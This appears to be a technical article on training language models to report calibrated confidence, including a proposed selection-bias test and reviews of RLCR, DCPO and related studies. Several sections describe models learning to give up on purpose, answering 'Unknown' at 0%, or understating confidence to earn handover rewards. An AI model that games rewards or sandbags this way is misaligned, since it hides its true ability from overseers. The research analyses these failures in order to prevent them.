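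Duplicating a record adds no information, so it shouldn't change a model's decisions. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) tested whether decisions stayed within 5 percentage points after duplication, and couldn't confirm that they did in any of eight combinations of model and subject. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) warned agents that the ranking of the documents they read might be biased. Across seven model families, the warning didn't reliably help and sometimes made things worse. This second study is the closest to a test for track records, but a general warning doesn't tell a model how large a correction to make.

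### A proposed test with computable answers

No published test appears to keep a model's record fixed while changing only the description of how the developer selected the model. Such a test would be easy to build. *CogBias* (2026) already has the two main components. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger for a bias, and tasks whose correct answers a program can compute.

Every prompt would report an agent that completed 18 of 20 tasks and ask for the probability that it completes the next one. The number of candidates and the account of the selection would vary:

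| Account of the selection | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several separate candidates, with rates known to follow Beta(6, 4) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Best of several separate candidates, recipe unknown | 86.4% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| Best of several test runs by one model | 80.0% | 76.7% | 72.0% | 65.3% |

In the first row, the number of rivals is irrelevant for the reason Dawid gave. In the second, the recipe is equally likely to be strong, with candidates following Beta(8, 2), or weak, with candidates following Beta(4, 6). A score of 18 implies a rate of 86.7% if the recipe is strong and 73.3% if it is weak. With 16 candidates, the best score from a strong recipe would usually be 19 or 20. The chance that it is exactly 18 is 1.8%, compared with 4.3% for a weak recipe. The probability that the recipe is strong is therefore 1.8 / (1.8 + 4.3), or 30%, so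 the estimate is 30% of the way from 73.3% to 86.7%, or about 77%.

For the third row, if F(x) is the probability that a model with success rate p completes at most x of 20 tasks, the probability of each p after k runs is proportional to

p⁵ × (1 − p)³ × (F(18)ᵏ − F(17)ᵏ)

and a short program can compute its average.

A second set of prompts would add ten fresh tasks, with either four or nine successes, to see how much weight the model gives them. Under the first account, the estimate should be 70% with four successes and 82.5% with nine. In the account where the agent trained on the original 20 tasks, those tasks no longer count, so the estimates should be 50% and 75%, a difference twice as large.

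With an unknown recipe, the fresh results should move the estimate by 14 points for a lone candidate, 16.5 for the best of 16, and only 12.5 for the best of 100. The shift is smaller for the best of 100 because a top score of 18 among that many candidates already shows that the recipe is weak. A model that has only learned to trust fresh tasks more whenever it reads about selection would get the last case wrong.

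### Scoring and controls

The average distance from the computed answers is the simplest score, but it mixes arithmetic mistakes with neglect of the selection. A second score would compare answers to paired prompts:

responsiveness = (estimate for 1 candidate − estimate for 16) / correct difference

A model that ignores the account scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one that overcorrects scores more than 1. The correct difference is 9.1 points for the second row of the table and 8.0 for the third. It is zero for the first row, so the score there is the number of points the estimate moves. The three results have to be read together, because a model that ignores selection gets a perfect result on the first row, and one that subtracts about 8 points whenever a prompt mentions 16 candidates gets nearly perfect results on the other two.

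Testing against computed answers also takes far fewer tasks than testing against actual outcomes. If the right answer is 72%, it would take the outcomes of about 500 simulated tasks to show with reasonable confidence that 72% is a better forecast than 80%.

The number of candidates might influence a model just by appearing in the prompt. Malberg and colleagues found that an irrelevant number shifted most models' answers. Some prompts should therefore mention 16 or 100 of something unrelated, such as the company's offices. Another control is a test of unknown difficulty, where more rivals should raise the estimate instead of lowering it. The accounts should be similar in length and avoid words such as "lucky" or "biased".

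Each model should answer with and without the ability to run code. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that writing code greatly improved models' answers to questions about causes and statistics. If a model does well only with code, it can model the selection but can't do the integration without it. Each prompt also needs several attempts and several wordings, since a single correct answer may not be repeatable. Twelve cells, two labels for whose record it is, 20 cover stories and five attempts would make 2,400 prompts.

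### The model's own record and another's

The two labels would describe the same record as either the model's own or another model's. The correct answers are identical, so any difference in the model's answers shows favoritism or excessive modesty. Du and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave models data on how a drink affected health and changed only the drink's name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was good for people and "UltraSugar" was bad for them, whatever the data showed.

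Malberg and colleagues came closer by asking models to rate how likely an event was for themselves and for someone else, and how far a success or failure was due to their own qualities. GPT-4o was only slightly more optimistic about itself (0.14), but it credited itself for successes much more than it blamed itself for failures (0.59).

A real model may have good reason to treat its own record differently. If it has information showing it is much better than the agents in the prompt, Beta(6, 4) isn't its prior. The prompts should therefore use invented skills that it can't have information about and state that the distribution includes the model. A third label, such as a machine that sorts seeds, would show whether the model treats AI systems in general differently from other things.

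### Models that recognize the puzzle

Because survivorship bias is famous, a model that recognizes a question about survivors might answer from memory and lower its estimate automatically. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. The first row of the table would reveal an automatic reduction, because the estimate there should not change.

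Hints can also raise scores without any improvement in reasoning. In CausalGame, an oversight let some agents see the name of the hidden scenario, which included words such as "trap". Survival averaged 18.5 points higher on those trials than after Chen and colleagues removed the name. A test for track records should keep its prompts private, as Gray Swan does, and generate new cover stories and numbers for each model. Researchers could also ask the model afterwards whether it recognized the problem and analyze separately the cases where it says it did, although its answer may not be reliable.

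A harder version of the test would hide the question inside ordinary work. The agent would find its 18 successes in a log and an explanation of how it was selected in a separate release note, and the user would ask in passing whether to trust it with a job. Some agents that do well on the explicit prompts might never open the note. If there were no note, the best response would be to ask how many candidates there were, or to give a range.

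## Training models to assess themselves accurately

A developer can train a model to state accurate probabilities by making part of its reward depend on them. The obvious penalty, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it always states 60%, it misses by 0.4 on right answers and 0.6 on wrong ones, for an average penalty of 0.48. If it always states 100%, it misses only on wrong answers, by 1 each time, and its average penalty falls to 0.40.

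A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring probabilities that gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score is one example. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the average squared error is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the model does best by stating q = p. In the example, stating 60% gives an average error of 0.24, and stating 100% gives 0.40. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the true probability, because it uses only the stated probability and the outcome of each attempt.

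### Rewarding the answer and the probability together

If squared error were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by keeping the usual reward for a right answer and subtracting the squared error. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

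reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 60% confidence earns 0.84 when it is right and loses 0.36 when it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p and it states q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². An honest model therefore earns p² on average, and any exaggeration or understatement lowers the reward. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by giving the answer most likely to be right.

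The RLCR reward can also be derived from the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. Suppose a developer draws the threshold t at random with density 2 × (1 − t), which favors low thresholds, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Averaged over the thresholds, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², exactly as in RLCR. Tan and colleagues prove that other mixtures of thresholds also give rewards that encourage both honesty and accuracy.

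Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model for correctness alone, and a separate classifier to predict whether that copy's answers were right. The table shows results on new HotpotQA questions and on six other tests.

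| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate run on mathematics, calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and accuracy was again about the same (72.7% compared with 72.9%).

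Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from learning the overall success rate. The Brier score was 0.37 with correctness-only training and 0.21 with RLCR. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated that figure for every question would have scored 0.24. Knowing which questions were hard accounts for the remaining 0.03.

The reward improved the RLCR model's calibration more than the prompt did, which told the model to write down its reasons for doubt before stating a probability. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only model the same instructions, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the instructions, the RLCR model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

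On new kinds of question, the probabilities that the RLCR model gave to contradictory answers still added up to more than 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the method so that the model gives several answers at once, each with its own probability. If a question has only one right answer, an additional reward keeps the total at or below 100%. However, the model's first answer can be less accurate. On a test of medical diagnosis, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

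### Rewards that make giving up worthwhile

RLCR depends on the balance between its reward for correctness and its penalty for squared error in stated confidence. If the penalty counted double, a model that honestly stated its chance p of being right would earn p × (2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 50%. With a 30% chance of being right, it would lose 0.12 on average by trying, and nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

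Tan and colleagues worked out when a model can't gain by lowering its own chance of success. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A model that has a chance p of being right, and honestly reports it, earns p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p) on average. If the scoring is proper, the slope of this average in p is f(p) − g(p), because the other terms cancel. The model therefore gains from a better chance of success as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence.

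The reward for a right answer, f, rises with confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer, g, falls, so the gap between them is smallest near zero confidence. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, it does so at every confidence level. If the squared error has weight k, the rewards at zero confidence are 1 − k for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so k can be at most 1, which is the value RLCR uses.

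To see whether models exploit a faulty reward, Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with some passages missing. The table shows its accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
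| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight cut accuracy by 16% on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. Near the end of such runs, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" and stated 0%. The effect varied a lot between datasets. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the weight brought accuracy close to zero at every difficulty, while on another it made almost no difference.

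Rewards that meet the condition can still differ in which mistakes they penalize more. Tan and colleagues designed some that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. Stating the true probability is best under all of them, but models don't learn to do this perfectly, and their remaining errors tended to be the kind penalized less. A developer could therefore favor caution by penalizing overconfidence more when failures would be serious.

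### Training the probability separately

Another way to stop a model from sabotaging its answers is to lock them in before training its confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question first, then rewarded only the probability q it gave that its answer was right. The reward was the logarithmic score, which is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This is also a proper scoring rule, because if the answer has probability p of being right, the average score is highest where p / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q), which means q = p.

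The logarithmic score penalizes very confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 4.6 points, twice as many as one at 90%, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. At 100% the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues limited how close the scored probability could get to 0% or 100%. Without such a limit, adding the logarithmic score to a correctness reward fails Tan and colleagues' condition at any weight.

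On TriviaQA, this training reduced the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%.

Ma and colleagues also separate the two goals, but train them at the same time. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness and applies a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The target for the stated confidence combines whether this attempt was right with the success rate across eight attempts at the same question. The success rate is a less noisy guide to difficulty than a single result.

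Ma and colleagues argue for separating accuracy and calibration because the two goals interfere when one reward combines them. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident responses are right more often. Reinforcing correct responses then also reinforces confident ones, so average confidence rises when it should fall. Under these assumptions, they prove that the updates that improve accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions.

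The proof treats the success rate that confidence should match as fixed. In practice, better accuracy also helps close the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while average confidence rises from 80% to 83%, overconfidence falls from 30 points to 23. The result is also compatible with the proof for RLCR, which concerns the best final behavior and not the steps towards it.

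The evidence that interference harms accuracy is mixed. On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and RLCR 56.5%, with similar calibration errors of 0.13 and 0.14. A model trained only for correctness scored 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, just 0.9 points above RLCR. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later tested both methods on eight mathematics benchmarks and found RLCR slightly more accurate than DCPO or correctness-only training.

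DCPO's confidence reward penalizes the distance between the model's stated confidence and a target, which Tan and colleagues point out isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves 60% of attempts at a question, and the target is the average of that rate and the individual result. The target is then 80% for right attempts and 30% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell right attempts from wrong ones earns the most reward by stating 80% every time, which is 20 points above its actual success rate.

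### Habitual confidence values

A reward can correct a stated probability only if the model sometimes states a different one. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Most used the same few high values, whether or not the answer was right.

They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. Its calibration error fell during training, but its AUROC didn't rise. The model shifted weight among its usual confidence values, which brought average confidence closer to accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

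The cause is that the push towards a particular value depends on how often the model already states it:

push towards a value = probability of stating it × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

Suppose the true chance of success is 40%, but the model states 95% in 999 of 1,000 attempts and 40% in the remaining one. The push towards 40% is then about 0.0003. If the model stated 40% in one attempt out of ten, the push would be 90 times as strong.

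RLCR can improve discrimination. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, the model's average AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after. Damani et al. and Bani-Harouni et al. also found improvements.

Wang and colleagues added a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning to give the model more confidence values to choose from. They collected 50 attempts at each question and set each attempt's target confidence to the average of the question's success rate and that attempt's result. They then picked the same number of examples for every target value, so the model trained on low and middling probabilities as often as high ones. All five of the confidence-training methods they tested gave better calibration and discrimination after this stage.

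### Transfer to new kinds of task

Training a model's confidence on one kind of question also improves it on other kinds, but much less. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics, then tested on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others covering general knowledge, reading and reasoning.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
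| Correctness only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Supervised stage, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The RLCR model answered 65% of questions correctly in mathematics and 44% elsewhere. If it had kept the confidence level that suited mathematics, it would have been about 21 points overconfident on the new subjects. Damani and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's overall confidence level transfers less well than its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. When their HotpotQA model moved to other tests, its AUROC barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68, while its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to predict correctness, and they reduced the calibration error with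 a small number of graded answers from the new task.

The benefit also depends on the task. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA and tested it on two multiple-choice exams. On medical questions, the calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On questions about everyday knowledge, it barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29, though the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. A simple classifier that uses the model's activations was as well calibrated as Rewarding Doubt on TriviaQA, but its calibration error on the everyday questions was 0.48. A developer who relies on such internal signals would also have to recheck them on each new kind of task.

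### Agents that learn to predict failure

An agent's confidence is most useful before the agent finishes, when someone can still step in. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes training a Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. After each action, the agent stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each training task. The reward combined success with the squared error of each stated probability against the attempt's final result.

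With four versions of this reward, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average stated probability of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. About 20% of attempts succeeded both before and after training, but failed attempts contributed many more steps.

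Because failed attempts tend to be longer, failure is also easy to predict late in a task. A predictor that used only the step number, treating every later step as less promising, had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 over all steps, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for the trained agents' stated probabilities. But over the first three steps, the predictor's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, while the agents' was 0.74 to 0.79, up from 0.69 before training.

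The agent had mainly become better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. Among attempts at the same task, its early confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards, and no version improved significantly. This self-knowledge can help a user decide whether to give the agent a task, but it would help much less in deciding whether to stop one attempt and start another.

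In a repeat of the experiment in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the model did get somewhat better at telling attempts apart. The gain was clear at the first step, smaller over the first three, and absent over whole attempts. The gain may not have come from scoring the probabilities, because a control run that rewarded only the format of the answers gave similar results over the first three steps.

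In a separate experiment on recorded shopping tasks, the choice of scoring rule made little difference to discrimination. Six ways of scoring confidence gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when confidence wasn't scored. Even the model trained with the improper distance penalty, one of the six, ranked steps well, because a model can exaggerate its probabilities and still keep them in the right order.

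### Practiced tasks and selected models

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating its success rate on the tasks the developer scores. If the model has already practiced those tasks, that rate is too high for new ones. Suppose it solves 85% of practiced tasks and 65% of new ones. Stating 85% gets the best score in training, but on new tasks it makes the model overconfident by 20 points and adds 0.04 to its Brier score, compared with stating 65%.

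The size of the problem depends on how often training repeats the same tasks. Damani and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, so it had never trained on a question when they scored its confidence. Its calibration error of 0.03 on new HotpotQA questions suggests that practice caused little inflation. Ma and colleagues trained on each question three times, but they tested on other benchmarks, including hard competitions, so we can't tell from their results how much the repetition mattered.

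The safest approach is to reserve some tasks for training confidence alone. On those tasks, the developer would reward only the stated probability, not the answer, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did. Updating the model's weights could still change its answers, so the developer would have to remeasure accuracy after training.

Choosing among trained candidates by test score can also make an accurate self-assessment look wrong. Suppose the agent that completed 18 of 20 test tasks has a real success rate of 81%. If its training worked perfectly, it will state 81% on average, and it will look 9 points underconfident against its test results. A developer who raises its confidence to match the score will add the winner's curse to its self-assessment. The curse also applies when a developer chooses the candidate with the lowest measured calibration error. In both cases, the developer needs new tasks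 to measure the chosen model's calibration.

Tan and colleagues note that grading errors also carry over into trained confidence. If an automatic judge approves some wrong answers, the model will learn to state the judge's approval rate instead of its own true success rate.

### Learning from failures and from a record

If the training data contained only successes, a model would score best under any proper scoring rule by always stating 100% confidence. The data therefore have to include failures, but a model that imitates failed attempts may learn to repeat their mistakes. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their supervised stage by training the stated confidence on all attempts and the reasoning only on the correct ones.

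Picking equal numbers of examples for each confidence value pulls average confidence towards 50%, even if the model usually succeeds. The later reinforcement learning can correct this because it uses the model's attempts in their natural proportions. In mathematics, the calibration error was 0.14 after the supervised stage and 0.09 after RLCR.

None of these experiments gave the model a record of its past results. The confidence it learned is stored in its weights, so it goes out of date if the model gets a new tool or starts doing a different kind of work. A record kept by outside software would stay current, but the model would have to learn to use it. If every record in training showed about the same success rate, the model could ignore the record and memorize the rate.

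A developer could simulate varied track records. A program would draw success rates for imaginary candidates, run a simulated test, choose a winner and describe how it made the choice. The model would then predict whether the winner completes its next task. Under a proper scoring rule, the best prediction is the Bayesian estimate, which takes the selection into account.

However, the model would have very little incentive to read how the score was selected. In the earlier example, a score of 18 out of 20 implies an 80% success rate if it came from a single run, and 72% if it was the best of 16 runs by the same model. If half of the prompts described each case, a model that ignored the difference could answer 76% every time, and this would add only 0.0016 to its average squared error. Such a small difference would be hard to learn from outcomes, because a single prediction's squared error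 is 0.06 after a success and 0.58 after a failure. Since the program can compute the right answer, the developer could instead reward the model for being close to that answer, and keep different cases for testing.

### The incentive to understate ability

Under RLCR, a model gains little by raising its chance of success on hard questions, though it never gains by lowering that chance. Going from a 5% to a 10% chance adds 0.05 to the average reward in ordinary training, but only 0.0075 (0.10² − 0.05²) under RLCR.

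Any further penalty for trying can then make giving up the better choice. Suppose a developer also subtracts 0.02 for long reasoning, to save computing time, and a hard question takes long reasoning to get a 10% chance of success. Trying earns an average of 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 in ordinary training, but 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 under RLCR. The model does better by giving a quick wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0. Halving the weight of the squared error would raise the average reward for trying to 0.035, and stating the true probability would still be best.

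A proper scoring rule also stops favoring honesty if the stated probability affects the model's reward in other ways. Suppose software passes a task to a person whenever the model states less than 50%, and gives the model 0.4 for a sensible handover. A model with a 60% chance of success earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and attempting the task. It earns 0.4 by stating 49%, so training would teach it to understate its ability. To avoid this, the developer could score confidence on separate tasks where the stated number doesn't affect what happens next.

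A model that has learned to give up on hard questions will look well calibrated, because it states 0% confidence and then fails. Its average accuracy may hardly change if most questions are easy. It is therefore useful to train the same model with and without the confidence reward, as Tan and colleagues did, and see whether the reward lowers accuracy on the hardest questions.
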